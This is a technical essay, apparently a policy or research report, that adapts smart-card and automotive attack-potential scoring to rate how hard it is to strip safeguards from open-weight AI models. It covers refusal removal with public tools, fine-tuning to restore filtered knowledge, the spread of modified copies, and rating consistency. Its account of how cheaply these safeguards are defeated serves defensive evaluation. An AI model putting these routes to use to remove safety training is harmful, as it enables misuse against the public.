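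Common Criteria evaluators can also dismiss an attack that takes too long to be useful. In ENISA's example, a week-long attack on a card is impractical if the card's keys stop working within days of a reported loss. If the card holds a key that the whole system shares, an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile. ENISA suggests a general limit of three to five years, which is about how long issuers take to replace a generation of cards. No issuer cancels or replaces a downloaded model, so a slow attack on one becomes pointless only if attackers can get a better model in the meantime.

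### Scoring the discovery and the repetition

Unlike evaluators using the general method, smart card evaluators score discovering an attack and repeating it separately. The card's users want to know how much effort it takes to develop an attack, and how much it takes to repeat it once someone has posted instructions online.

Identification is the work of producing the step-by-step script, including showing that the attack succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating the attack on another card, and evaluators assume that a different person does this with the script in hand. ENISA's main point values are:

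| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 |
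| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 |
| Samples needed | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |

Evaluators then add the two totals. Suppose that an expert (5) works out an attack in three weeks (3) with specialised equipment (3), public information (0) and five cards (0). Identification scores 11. A proficient person (2) can repeat the attack in less than a day (3) with the same equipment (4), so exploitation scores 9. The attack scores 20 in total.

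The smart card bands also differ from the general ones. According to O'Donoghue, a card needs 16 points to resist Basic attackers, 21 for Enhanced-Basic, 25 for Moderate and 31 for High. The card in the example therefore resists only Basic attackers.

The scheme gives more points for time spent on exploitation than on identification, so a card's rating rises more when an attack is slow to repeat than when it is slow to discover. This is reasonable for cards, because a criminal who wants to rob a thousand cardholders may have to repeat the attack a thousand times.

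ENISA makes an exception if the first attacker extracts a master key that every card shares. Exploitation then scores zero, because the script can include the key.

### Followers need only a download

The first attacker may spend months defeating a safeguard, but can then publish the altered weights for anyone to download. Followers need only a computer, owned or rented, that can run the model. They don't need training data, fine-tuning skill or knowledge of the safeguard.

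If evaluators add the scores for the two phases, the total does not show this difference. If defeating a model's safeguard takes experts in several fields (7), more than four months (6) and several types of bespoke equipment (7), identification scores 20. If exploitation scores nothing, as with the master key, the total is 20, the same as for the card in the earlier example. But anyone can use the modified model once it is public, while each new attack on the card takes a skilled person with specialised equipment several hours.

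Twenty is also the highest total a model could get on this scale if its attackers needed only public information, so evaluators could never find that it resisted more than a Basic attacker, however good its safeguard. O'Donoghue makes the related complaint that evaluators apply the smart card method to connected devices, which it was never meant for, because there are few established alternatives. For those devices, he contends, the main danger is an attack that scales.

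Modified copies of popular models are already easy to find. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 models without the usual refusals among more than 700,000 searched on Hugging Face. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A few hugely popular models pull the average above the typical figure, and one person may download a model many times. The number of new ones rose from 42 a month in April 2023 to 872 a month in March 2025.

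Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original refusal-removed models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, about 2.4 per original. Compression lets a model run on ordinary consumer hardware, so the people who make these copies reduce the equipment that followers need. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies.

These figures are approximate. 10a Labs counted repositories, and different repositories may contain the same weights. It used GPT-5 to classify them without measuring its error rate. The search covered only Hugging Face, so it missed copies on other sites and on private computers.

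A takedown removes one source, but other copies remain. One of the three large repackaging accounts, which held 936 compressed copies, later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that the account's models are still available elsewhere.

A developer can expect somebody to publish a version of any widely used model with its refusals removed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* covers ten base models, nine of which already had public versions of this kind. Its author tested releases for five of the nine but did not check how often the releases for the other four still refused.

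There is much less evidence about capability training, because these counts cover models whose refusals somebody has removed. A follower who wants a model with new dangerous abilities may find nothing to download yet.

### Rating the follower and withholding credit

Breier and Hou found that the same attack could be rated in any band, depending on assumptions about the attacker. They propose rules to make these assumptions consistent, and two of the rules suit released models well.

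The first rule is to rate a follower, meaning someone who reproduces a known attack. For example, using an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a chip's start-up checks scores an estimated 27 for the first attacker and 11 for a follower, because the search for the right position and timing falls from months to days. Cars stay in service for well over a decade, so procedures and secrets have plenty of time to spread. The rule exempts attacks whose difficult part attackers must repeat on every unit, but this exemption can't apply to a model if every download is identical.

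For a model, the follower's score depends on what the first attacker has published. The following ratings are invented for illustration and use the general Common Criteria points:

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker, working out a new method | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Follower with the published method | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
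| Follower with the modified weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every model eventually scores 0, the follower's score alone cannot help compare safeguards. Some attackers will also keep their work private. ENISA concedes that full sharing is a worst-case assumption, since rival criminal organisations may not want to help each other. An intelligence service would have similar reasons for secrecy. The first attacker's score remains useful in these cases and gives some idea of how soon a modified copy might appear.

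A rating should therefore give both scores and never add them. For the model in the table, it could accurately state that producing a harmful version takes 16 points of effort, 4 once somebody publishes the method, and none once somebody publishes the modified weights. A safeguard that raised only the first score might still be worth having if it gave other defences enough time to be put in place.

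Breier and Hou's other rule is to give no credit for resistance until there is evidence of it. They distinguish between documented evidence, such as an evaluation summary, and demonstrated evidence, meaning reviewable test results from a production-representative unit. A description of the design counts as neither, because it shows that a defence exists but not how strong it is.

They require demonstrated evidence when the harm would be major or severe and a successful attack would spread beyond one unit or defeat a check that other protections depend on. Harmful modifications to a model can always spread, so a developer who claims that a model cannot give severely harmful help should have to meet this standard. TAR's developers had published tests, but Qi and colleagues could show how fragile the defence was only because they could run the attacks themselves.

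Suppose a developer releases a model with a new safeguard and estimates that an expert would need three months to defeat it, which scores 16 points (6 for expertise and 10 for time). The developer describes the safeguard publicly but publishes no tests of it. If a proficient person needs at most a day to get the same model to do the harmful task when the safeguard is absent, evaluators should rate the protected model at 3 points (3 for expertise and 0 for time). They can raise the first attacker's score later if reviewable tests support the developer's estimate.

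This rule may undervalue a good defence for a while, and small developers could find the testing expensive. But the alternative is worse for open weights, because a developer who overestimates a safeguard cannot recall the weights after release.

### Why a rating needs a date

The effort needed to attack a fixed set of weights can only fall. Known attacks don't stop working, and researchers publish new ones. Computing power gets cheaper, and software automates tasks that used to require skill. The refusal-removal tool that 10a Labs describes accounted for none of the new models in October 2025 and more than half in November. Agents are also improving quickly. In the original PostTrainBench results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months later, scored 23.2%.

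Under the smart card rules, when an evaluator invents a new type of attack, the time and skill spent inventing it count towards the score until a date later set by the certification body. ENISA also expects to revise its equipment categories as computing power grows and tools become cheaper. Two evaluators working a year apart can therefore rate the same model differently, and an undated score could mislead a buyer.

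*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (European Commission, 2024) sets the rules for the EU's Common Criteria scheme, EUCC. A certificate is valid for at most five years unless a national authority approves a longer period. When it expires, or if the certification body suspends or withdraws it, the holder must immediately stop promoting the product as certified. Products sold under the certificate must be strictly identical to the one the laboratory tested.

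Threats to a product may change before its certificate expires. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), sets out what happens when a certification body reassesses the unchanged product against the new threats. If the product passes, the body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

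These provisions would have less effect on an open-weight model:

| EUCC provision | Effect on a smart card | Likely effect on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The maker stops selling the card as certified, and issuers replace old cards over time | The developer stops advertising the rating, but every copy keeps working |
| Products must match the certified one | Customers know which version the laboratory tested | The rating covers the original weights, but attackers can still use altered ones |
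| Reassessment | The maker can correct a weakness and seek a new certificate | The developer can correct the next release but not existing copies |

A lapsed rating would still help people making new decisions. A hospital choosing a model could see that the evidence was old. The developer could decide against releasing a more capable model with the same safeguard, and a hosting site could stop offering the weights.

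Five years is probably too long to keep a model's rating, because the skill needed to remove refusals changed so much in a single month. Reviewing the rating every few months would be more realistic, or sooner if something important happens. Breier and Hou reopen a decision when the design or the assumed attackers change, when a new secret or security check needs protection, or when somebody publishes an attack on the same family of components. Evaluators should also reopen a model's rating when a modified copy that meets the definition of success appears, because the follower's score is zero from then on.

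## A worked rating of four ways to modify a model

An evaluator can use the point values in the general Common Criteria (2022) method unchanged to rate attacks on released models. The table rates four attacks this way, from downloading a copy someone else has modified to months of capability training. The ratings are illustrations based on published experiments, since no laboratory appears to have evaluated these attacks.

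In every case the attacker relies on public information and has unlimited access to the weights. Both factors score 0, so only time, expertise and equipment can add points.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading a modified copy | Up to one day: 0 | Layman: 0 | Standard: 0 | 0 | Basic |
| Removing refusals with a public tool | Up to one day: 0 | Proficient: 3 | Standard: 0 | 3 | Basic |
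| Restoring filtered knowledge | Up to one month: 4 | Expert: 6 | Specialised: 4 | 14 | Moderate |
| Training a dangerous capability | Up to three months: 10 | Multiple experts: 8 | Bespoke: 7 | 25 | Beyond High |

The evidence supports some of these levels much better than others.

### Downloading a modified copy: 0 points

A layman can download a small modified model and use it within a day, and may be able to use one without downloading it. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend models without their usual refusals. Of these, 110 mention a link to the messaging service Telegram, where people with no technical skill can use such a model through an ordinary chat.

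The rating is less certain for the largest models, which Tse and colleagues note take substantial computing power and expertise to run. A trillion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes, which is far too much for a laptop but fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Anyone can rent such a server for $16 an hour, at $2 per GPU-hour, so the equipment is still standard. Setting it up may take a proficient person, which would raise the score to 3 until somebody offers the model as a ready-made service.

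### Removing refusals: 3 points or fewer

The 3 points are for a proficient modifier, but the score is probably 0 for any model the one-command tool can handle. The number of accounts publishing refusal-removed models rose from about 640 to more than 1,055 after the tool appeared, according to 10a Labs. This is consistent with a lower skill requirement, although some of the newcomers may already have been skilled.

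Three points remain reasonable for a model with an unusual design or extra defences, because the modifier has to try several settings and check that the model still works. Forty trials of half an hour each would take 20 hours, which still scores 0 for time. A model that relies on refusals fails at every level whether the total is 0 or 3.

### Restoring filtered knowledge: 14 points, with doubts

The 4 points for equipment have to come from the data, for example if the modifier must license a collection of technical texts. Computing power does not justify them, since the fine-tuning attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two chips that anyone can rent. Finding and preparing data, along with failed trials, would probably also take up most of the month.

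The expert level depends on whether a known method works. Fine-tuning a model on the missing subject follows a published recipe, so a proficient person could do it, and that rating would reduce the total to 11. But the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning, at least up to 305 million tokens. An attacker would have to find better data or devise a better attack, and devising attacks takes an expert. The 14 points are therefore an estimate for an attack that nobody has yet demonstrated on those models.

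The amount of fine-tuning needed varies greatly with the safeguard and the definition of success. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most heavily medical documents, 20% of the training text. For some models, they also added a suppression step after every 50 ordinary training steps. This step adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

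Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest model needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million, about twenty times as many, after filtering and suppression. Suppression made less difference in smaller models, and tripled the fine-tuning needed for the smallest.

A twentyfold increase sounds impressive, but it adds nothing to the score. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the longer attack takes:

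6 × 1.03 billion × 2.09 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations

That would take one H100 about 23 seconds at the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured. Even their 305-million-token attack, made twenty times longer, would take about 85 hours on eight of the chips they used. That fits within the month already allowed for the attack, so the total would stay at 14. Suppression would raise the score only if the modifier ran out of suitable text or had to invent a new method.

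Different definitions of success probably explain part of the gap between 0.10 million tokens and 305 million, although the models and subjects also differed. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues asked expert-level questions. These tests can give different results for the same model. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest suppressed models, the two caught up with models that had filtering alone at predicting the papers, but still did worse than them on medical questions.

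### Training a dangerous capability: 25 points for an attack that has not succeeded

The attacker in the last rating is roughly the one Wallace and colleagues assumed for gpt-oss. In biology, this attacker needs experts in both the subject and machine learning, which are clearly different fields (8 points). The equipment is bespoke (7 points) because the computing costs millions of dollars and specialists have to write some of the data. An evaluator who counted the computing and the data as different types of bespoke equipment, used in separate steps, would give 9 points for equipment instead, for a total of 27.

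The three months are a guess, because Wallace and colleagues do not report how long the work took. Their attack failed to reach OpenAI's threshold, so it would have no score in a Common Criteria evaluation. The 25 points are for a hypothetical attack that uses similar resources and succeeds.

AI agents might reduce this score more than any of the others. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested took 104 hours to train a small model to the level of its vendor's own assistant version. If agents could train a dangerous capability as quickly, the time would score 1 instead of 10, and the total would be 16, which is Moderate. So far the evidence covers only ordinary abilities in a model with 4 billion parameters.

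### Three imagined releases

Suppose three developers each claim that their model cannot do the same harmful task to a stated standard, even after modification. The first model has the ability but refuses to use it. The second lacks the necessary knowledge because its developer filtered the training data. The third is the weakest, far below the standard in both knowledge and reasoning.

| Release | Easiest successful attack | Score for the first attacker | Strongest attacker it resists | Score once a modified copy is public |
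|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | Removing refusals | 3 | None | 0 |
| Filtered training data | Restoring the knowledge | 14 | Enhanced-Basic | 0 |
| Far below the standard | Training the capability | 25 | High | 0 |

The filtered model may also refuse requests, but removing its refusals does not add another 3 points, because the evaluator rates the attack path as a whole. The evaluator uses the highest level of expertise that any step needs and counts the extra day as part of the month.

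The filtered model's rating of 14 points also depends on a definition of success that does not let the user supply documents. If the definition allows this and suitable documents are public, the easiest attack is to remove the refusals and give the model those documents. That attack may rate only 3 points, the same as for the model with refusal training alone.

If every attempt to train the weakest model has failed, there is no successful attack to score. The developer should report that no attack succeeded and describe the strongest attack tried, rather than report 25 points as though somebody had measured them.

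All three scores fall to 0 when somebody publishes a modified copy that does the task. Tse and colleagues describe four groups of people who might use an open-weight model: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors.

Skilled developers with a single server and public tools could make a modified copy of the model whose only safeguard is refusing requests. The filtered model might require a professional team, and the weakest model might require a group with proprietary data and resources like the original developer's. The difference between 3, 14 and 25 points therefore affects who can make the first modified copy and probably how long it takes to appear, but it makes no difference to the people who download that copy.

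### The two-month ceiling

An attack that uses only public information and takes no more than two months cannot score above 24. Two months score 7 points, and the highest levels of expertise and equipment score 8 and 9:

7 + 8 + 0 + 0 + 9 = 24

Resistance to High attackers requires at least 25 points. If anyone modifies a model to do the harmful task within two months, the developer can no longer claim that level of resistance. This holds even if the attacker is an intelligence service that spent a billion dollars, because the table gives no extra points for team size or budget beyond the top levels.

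With fewer resources, an attack has to take longer to reach 25 points:

| Expertise and equipment | Points without time | Time needed to reach 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient, standard | 3 | Impossible: the maximum is 22 |
| Expert, standard | 6 | More than six months |
| Expert, specialised | 10 | More than four months |
| Multiple experts, specialised | 12 | More than three months |
| Multiple experts, bespoke | 15 | More than two months |
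| Multiple experts, multiple bespoke | 17 | More than two months |

A claim of resistance to High attackers must therefore cover slow attacks that use few resources as well as fast ones that use many. For example, an attack by an expert who works for six months with a rented server scores 23 points (17 + 6 + 0), so it must fail too. A large red team that works for one month cannot test this directly, so the model's developer would have to argue that the team can do in a month whatever one expert could do in six. That is plausible if the work consists of many separate trials, but less so if it depends on a new idea.

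The ceiling has two exceptions. An attack that needs the developer's secrets can score up to 11 more points. Common Criteria also permits intermediate values near a boundary. An evaluator could therefore give 8 points instead of 7 to an attack that takes 58 days, which would raise the maximum to 25.

A developer who uses the existing points has to accept their result, even if the ceiling seems too strict. If only a handful of organisations could afford a seven-week attack, the model may be well protected against nearly everyone else. That is an argument for changing the points for models, which the method allows an evaluation authority to do.

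### How much the 14-point score can move

The score for restoring filtered knowledge is at the very bottom of the Moderate band, and small changes in its assumptions have large effects:

| Change | Calculation | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 6 + 4 | 14 | Moderate |
| Standard equipment | 4 + 6 + 0 | 10 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Proficient modifier | 4 + 3 + 4 | 11 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Two months | 7 + 6 + 4 | 17 | Moderate |
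| Three months | 10 + 6 + 4 | 20 | High |
| Six months | 17 + 6 + 4 | 27 | Beyond High |

Changing the level of one factor can move the attack's rating anywhere from Enhanced-Basic to Beyond High. Time has the largest effect, because going from one month to six adds 13 points, more than the entire range for expertise or equipment.

In practice, several levels would probably change together, because they all depend on where the modifier gets the data. If public papers are good enough, a proficient person might finish in two weeks with standard equipment, for a total of 5 points (2 + 3 + 0). If specialists have to write the data first, the attack might take six months and need experts in two fields, for a total of 25 points (17 + 8 + 0). This total includes no points for the data itself, because that would count the specialists' work twice. Depending on the data source, the rating could therefore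 fall anywhere on the scale, from Basic to Beyond High.

Evaluators must base the rating on the easiest route that works, so one adequate public collection would put it at the low end. The developer cannot prove that no such collection exists, but testing the likely ones is cheap. By the earlier estimate, 40 trials on a 7-billion-parameter model cost about $500. An evaluator who has not run these tests should report a range and explain that it depends on the data, because a single figure of 14 would be far more precise than the evidence justifies.

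### A one-page declaration

A developer could publish the assumptions behind a rating on one page. The page would list the harmful goal, the computing power, data, skill, knowledge and tools allowed in the tests, and the effort needed by the first attacker and by later attackers. Each entry would include dated evidence.

There is also a formal reason to be this specific. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines a certificate of tamper resistance relative to a class of models and attack datasets, a threshold for success and a family of attacks. The certificate covers only the attacks in that family, and the model has to withstand all of them. The paper counts training updates, so a certificate that limits the attacker's compute must separately include any work done on the weights before training starts.

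The following declaration is for an imagined model with 7 billion parameters and filtered training data. All its details are invented.

| Entry | Declaration | Evidence and date |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The published 16-bit weights, or any version made from them, answer 60% of 300 unseen expert questions on a restricted subject. One attempt per question, no documents supplied, and no more than a 10% loss on a general test | An outside evaluator holds the questions. The released model scored 27% on 2 November 2026 |
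| Computing power | 2,000 GPU-hours on one rented server, or $4,000 at $2 an hour, including preparation and failed trials | Run logs, 3–20 November 2026 |
| Data | Public papers, then a licensed collection of technical texts costing $30,000. No data written for the attack | List of sources and licence, 3 November 2026 |
| Skill | One machine learning expert. No specialist in the restricted subject | Record of the team's experience, 2 November 2026 |
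| Knowledge | Public information only. The filtering rules and removed documents stay with two teams at the developer | Audit of access, 28 October 2026 |
| Tools | Public training software and a rented AI agent. Three types of fine-tuning, with 40 settings for each | Versions, settings and all 120 results, 20 November 2026 |
| First attacker's effort | 14 points: one month (4), expert (6), licensed data (4) | The attack reached 63% and succeeded in three of five repeats, 20 November 2026 |
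| Follower's effort | With the method, 8 points: one week (1), proficient (3), licensed data (4). With the modified weights, 0 | A second team repeated the attack in five days. A search of three hosting sites found no successful copy, 30 November 2026 |
| Date of rating | 1 December 2026. Review by 1 March 2027, or when a successful copy or easier attack appears | Signed by the outside evaluator |

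Suppose every trial on public papers failed and only the licensed collection worked. The developer could then call the model "robust to fine-tuning" and cite dozens of failed attacks. But the declaration shows that the model failed once the attacker spent $30,000 on better data, which many companies and some individuals can afford.

The rating also shows which attacks the tests left out. The goal excludes supplied documents, so the tests don't cover someone who uses the model with a textbook. The skill entry shows that no subject specialist took part, so the tests provide little evidence about a team that includes one. The phrase "robust to fine-tuning" alone would not show how many specialists, if any, the developer had hired.

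For followers, who have the published method, the attack takes 8 points. That is in the Basic band, so the model would no longer meet even the lowest Common Criteria level. This gives the developer a good reason to keep the successful settings private, but outsiders need them to check the result. One solution is for the outside evaluator to hold the full instructions, while the public declaration gives the type of attack, its cost and the outcome. The 14-point score would then hold only until somebody else worked out the attack and published it.

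## Whether ratings can be compared between raters and between releases

Suppose one evaluator reports that the easiest attack on a model scores 14 points, and another evaluator reports 14 for a different developer's model. A hospital choosing between them might conclude that the two models are equally hard to misuse. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Both evaluators would assign the same levels to the same attack.
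2. A point represents the same amount of effort on every factor.
3. A higher total means a harder attack.
4. Models with equal totals are equally well protected.

The evaluators also need to have used the same definition of success, searched about equally hard and worked at about the same time.

### One attack, four ratings

Car makers follow ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. One rating method in its annex adds up points for the same five factors as Common Criteria and converts the total into a feasibility rating. A low total means that an attack is highly feasible. Breier and Hou used this method to rate the attack in which an electromagnetic pulse disrupts a chip's start-up checks. Their result depended on who they assumed the attacker was:

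| Assumed attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker, with their own unit | 17 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low |
| Follower, with their own unit | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High |
| Follower, in a workshop | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Follower, with a stranger's car | 1 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 21 | Low |

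The four totals cover all four ratings in the standard. The medium rating spans 6 points and the low rating 5, but the assumption about what attackers already know changes the total by 16 points, and the assumption about access changes it by up to 10.

Breier and Hou produced all these figures themselves and have not measured how often independent analysts disagree. The totals also differ because each one correctly rates a different attacker. A scheme can prevent this kind of disagreement by specifying which attacker to rate. For released models, access always scores 0, which rules out the totals of 15 and 21. Reporting separate scores for the first attacker and the follower resolves the gap between 27 and 11.

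Other critics of the car standard have also focused on access. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (2022), Greiner, Massierer and colleagues describe the difficulty of rating attacks realistically and consistently at a company that supplies car makers. According to Breier and Hou, the team found that the points method gave inconsistent and often unrealistic results, and that analysts understood "window of opportunity" very differently. The team proposed modified scales.

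*WOLVES* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces expert judgement of the access factor with a simulation. It models a Bluetooth attack by one attacker on one target, using two UK motorways, and estimates the probability that the attack succeeds. Breier and Hou report that it also criticises the factor for not distinguishing remote attacks from physical ones. These objections are serious for cars but matter little for open-weight models, because every evaluator should give access the same score.

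Evaluators can still disagree about the other factors. *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity* (Andrukiewicz and Krawiec, 2025) gives an example from a Polish test laboratory, which had to show that its attack on software for remote electronic signatures was demanding enough for AVA_VAN.5, which requires 25 points. The laboratory gave the attack 29 points: 7 for taking more than a month, 8 for multiple experts, 11 for critical knowledge, 1 for easy access and 2 for specialised software.

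Two of these scores are open to challenge. The laboratory chose "multiple experts" because the attack required complex software, but Common Criteria reserves that level for attacks that need experts in quite different fields. It rated knowledge as critical because the testers had reviewed the source code, but the code would count as only sensitive if whole teams at the developer could see it. With the general method's values for an expert (6) and sensitive knowledge (7), the total is 23, which is too low. The laboratory also had an interest in a high score, because it needed to prove that its tests were demanding.

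The best measurement of disagreement comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 of its users. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% changed a severity rating. Organisations can also interpret the criteria differently, according to *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), a study of attacks on language models. Common Criteria evaluators may be more consistent, since they spend much longer on each product and must justify their scores, but nobody appears to have published a similar test of them.

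Even perfect agreement would not prove that a rating is useful. The car standard also allows analysts to calculate feasibility from four CVSS values:

*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

*V* stands for the type of access, *C* for the attack's complexity, *P* for the privileges it needs and *U* for whether a user has to do something. If an attack needs physical access, *V* is 0.20 and the other three values multiply to at most 0.556, so *E* cannot exceed 0.91. Any value up to 1.05 counts as very low feasibility. Breier and Hou point out that a key behind an open debugging port therefore gets the same rating as a key inside a tested security chip. Analysts would agree every time, but their ratings would not show how well either key is protected.

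### What a point is worth

The levels of each factor are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them. An expert is more skilled than a proficient person, but nobody has measured by how much. Krisper (2021) argues in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that adding such levels is mathematically undefined because the numbers are only labels. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) illustrates the problem by replacing the numbers with letters, which gives products such as B × C that have no clear meaning.

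Crude levels can also put risks in the wrong order. In an example that Krisper repeats, one leak releases an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another releases ten pounds once a week. The first loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second. But under a US military standard, the first leak would get a medium rating and the second a high rating, because both leaks count as frequent but a single ounce counts as negligible.

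Defenders of Common Criteria can reply that its levels are given unevenly spaced points rather than numbered 1, 2, 3, so the points set how much of one factor counts as equal to a given amount of another. Adding the points makes sense if these equivalences are about right, but critics can still object that nobody has shown that they are.

The choice of rates can reverse a ranking. Compare a layman who needs three months and specialised equipment with multiple experts who need one day and bespoke equipment. The car standard's points derive from the general Common Criteria method, but they treat everything between one month and six as a single level worth 17 points:

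| Attack | General Common Criteria points | ISO/SAE 21434 points |
|---|---|---|
| Layman, three months, specialised equipment | 10 + 0 + 4 = 14 (Moderate) | 17 + 0 + 4 = 21 (low feasibility) |
| Multiple experts, one day, bespoke equipment | 0 + 8 + 7 = 15 (Moderate) | 0 + 8 + 7 = 15 (medium feasibility) |

The experts' attack is rated slightly harder than the layman's under the general method but clearly easier under the car standard. The attacks are the same in both cases, so at least one of the scales must rank them in the wrong order.

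### Equal bands, different attackers

Both attacks are Moderate under the general method, so a model whose easiest attack was either of them would resist Enhanced-Basic attackers. But very different groups of people could carry out the two attacks. Millions of people without special skills could spend three months on an attack, while only a few organisations have experts in several fields and bespoke equipment.

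This difference matters for released models because one success is enough if the attacker publishes the result. Suppose 10,000 laymen are interested in the first model, and each has a 0.1% chance of trying, succeeding and publishing a modified copy. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

Suppose 20 organisations could attack the second model, and each has a 2% chance:

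1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

These figures are invented, but they show how two models in the same band can differ greatly in risk. The comparison also depends on how soon protection is needed. An organisation that decides to attack the second model could publish a copy the next day, while the layman would take three months.

Attack potential was never meant to measure likelihood, so equal totals can show at most that two attacks take equal effort. Anyone comparing how well two models are protected also needs the level assigned to each factor and an estimate of how many people meet those levels.

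### Comparing attacks without a total

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, argue against combining an attacker's effort into one number. They attacked a model that recognises German road signs by tampering with half of its training images, which reduced its accuracy from 94% to 6%. The attack took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds, and used 9% of the main processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

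They could combine several measures of the damage because each was a share between 0 and 1. But they found no common unit for steps, seconds and memory, so they report these separately. Choosing a hidden trigger and training a model each count as one step, even though they take different amounts of effort.

Their result does not prove that effort can never be a single value, because they measured only one attack and had no others to compare it with. Common Criteria solves the problem of units by letting experts decide how many points each level is worth. Evaluators of AI models could also convert computing, purchased data and staff time into dollars. Dollars would not capture everything, though, because an attacker with $100,000 may still be unable to find a willing virologist or access controlled records.

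Breier and Hou offer a way to compare attacks factor by factor. They write the levels that an attack *P* needs as a list:

**v**(*P*) = (time, expertise, knowledge, access, equipment)

An attack *P*′ dominates *P* if it needs no higher level than *P* on any of the five factors and can cause every harm that *P* can. This comparison uses only the order of the levels, so nobody has to convert expertise into an equivalent number of months. Under any scoring rule in which a higher level never lowers the total, the total for *P*′ will be no higher than the total for *P*.

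For example, suppose a proficient person can remove a model's refusals in a day with standard equipment, while an expert could get the same harmful help by retraining it for a month with specialised equipment. Refusal removal dominates retraining here because it gives the same help with less time, expertise and equipment. If the model lacks the necessary knowledge, removing its refusals does not give the same help, so it does not dominate retraining even though it is easier.

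Car engineers can use dominance to decide what to fix first. If attackers can read a key through an open debugging port, there is little point in testing whether they could also work it out from the chip's power consumption. Breier and Hou would have the engineers close the port and then reassess the power attack. The developer of an open-weight model can do this only before release or in the next version.

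The same idea extends to whole releases. Model B is at least as hard to misuse as model A if, for every known successful attack on B, some attack on A achieves the same harmful result without needing a higher level on any factor. A buyer who distrusts the points could still rely on this comparison.

However, dominance leaves many attacks unranked. The layman in the earlier example needs less skill and simpler equipment, but the experts need less time, so neither attack dominates the other. An open-weight attack that uses only public information can have 10 levels of time, 4 of expertise and 4 of equipment, which makes 160 combinations and 12,720 pairs. Dominance ranks 5,340 of those pairs, or 42%. If all five factors can vary, it ranks only about 17% of pairs. Real attacks are not spread evenly over the combinations, so the share in practice could be higher or lower.

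Experts could rank the remaining combinations directly, as they did for CVSS version 4.0. Its designers interviewed experts to put a simplified list of combinations in order, and a flaw's score depends on its place in that order (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026, *CRESS*). Hepp and colleagues had too many combinations to rank for their own score, which covers attacks that involve taking chips apart to learn how they work. They used a formula instead and based its weights on interviews in which specialists placed each level on a scale from "not critical" to "critical".

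For open-weight models, 160 combinations would be manageable, and dominance already settles many of the comparisons. A panel could compare descriptions of attackers, such as "an expert with one rented server and three months", which is easier than judging whether an expert deserves 6 points or 7. The panel's ranking would still be an opinion and would need revising as tools improved, but it would be a useful check on whether the existing points produce a sensible order.

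Until somebody does this, evaluators should treat a ranking as firm only if one attack dominates the other. For other rankings, they should publish the levels next to the totals, and readers should give little weight to a difference of a few points.

### How certification schemes keep ratings consistent

Certification schemes try to make ratings consistent by giving evaluators detailed rules for each type of product. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers devices with protective enclosures, such as payment terminals. Its points and bands differ from those for smart cards and from those in the general method.

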